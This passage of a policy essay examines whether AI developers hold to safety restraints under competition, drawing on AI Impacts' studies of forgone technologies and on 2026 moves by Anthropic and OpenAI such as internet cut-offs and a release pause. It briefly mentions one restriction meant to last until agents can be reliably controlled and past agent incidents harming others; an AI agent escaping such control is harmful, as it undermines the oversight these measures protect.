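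There is a good argument for conditional promises. In the email example, a company that promises to abstain whatever happens lets its rival ship alone and gain 3. A promise to abstain only as long as the rival also abstains gives the rival a reason to hold back. But such a promise must be specific enough for rivals to know what would trigger it, and "strongly consider" is too vague.

Anthropic's rewrite shows that a company can weaken a safety commitment because it expects competition, before any rival has forced it to. Afterwards, the company acted more cautiously than it had promised to. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April although its policy didn't require this, and in November it delayed training its next model. Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

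### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Some valuable technologies have gone unused for decades. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated, and warns that some of the lessons are speculative.

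| Technology | What it might have offered | Law | Shared norms | Private demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion | Not a main factor | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments | Weak, since the benefits are spread across the world |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives in some countries | A ban in Italy; safety rules that raised US building costs tenfold | Strong public opposition in many countries | Mixed, since much of the benefit is better public health |
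| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner | Review boards enforce ethical rules | Medical ethics | Unclear whether vaccine makers would have earned more |

Law and norms reinforced each other in the nuclear and medical cases. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk losing its standing among doctors as well as being fined. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Legal liability isn't a factor in AI Impacts' account of the three cases, so the cases don't show whether liability alone could sustain an omission.

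Norms can last a long time without laws behind them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the start of resistance to geoengineering to either 1974 or 2006. But norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. Governments may also break norms in secret. AI Impacts' best example is Soviet research on biological weapons.

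Low private demand may explain more of the restraint in the three cases than law or norms do. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The potential benefits were enormous, but it is unclear how much of them any single company could have kept. AI companies can charge customers directly for a useful agent, so they have a stronger incentive to build one.

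Omissions can also sustain themselves. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, builders improved more slowly, and nuclear power remained expensive. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but opposition has prevented the research that could show this. Omissions from agents are much less likely to sustain themselves, because companies already sell agents widely and learn from each version.

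An omission can last even if it is a bad one. The AI Impacts article treats public support for the current nuclear safety rules as a serious mistake, and delaying a vaccine by a month can lead to many deaths. A ban on agents that send email could likewise remain after the security problem that justified it has been solved.

Anthropic's browser agent can now open financial sites but still can't open adult sites or sites with pirated content. Demand may also help explain this difference, since many people want help with their finances.

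AI Impacts sees two difficulties in applying the nuclear example to AI. Regulators can easily tell when someone is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. And if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, it would not be enough for most developers to follow the rules. Neither difficulty matters much for an ordinary product feature, because customers can see whether an agent has it and one careless company usually can't endanger everyone.

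### The October cut-offs as a test

Competition does not always stop companies from adopting safety measures that slow their work. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their own research harder by cutting off internet access, even though they are close rivals. They announced the cut-offs two weeks apart. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that its earlier security measures were delaying its research.

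OpenAI's restriction depends on the company's own security measures, and Anthropic's is meant to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Neither reported condition depends on what rivals do, so neither would be met just because another developer trained on the live web and pulled ahead.

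However, the cut-offs affected only internal work, so they gave customers no reason to switch to a rival. According to Fortune, OpenAI also continued work on customer-facing products during its training pause in August. These cases show that companies will sometimes accept slower research for the sake of safety, but they provide little evidence about what a company would do if it were losing customers.

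The cut-offs also fit the version of the email example in which incidents do the developer more harm. The incidents since July had harmed others, but they had also delayed OpenAI's own work and brought unwelcome attention. OpenAI had also built a substitute for the live web, which made it easier to go without the real one. These changes could explain the cut-offs even if competition was as strong as before. If offline training produced clearly worse agents, the pressure to reconnect would grow.

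Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models is a harder test, because customers who want a newer model can buy one from a rival. The pause was only days old in early December. It would be much stronger evidence against the claim that companies always give in to competition if a rival released a clearly better model and Anthropic still waited for its classifiers to improve.
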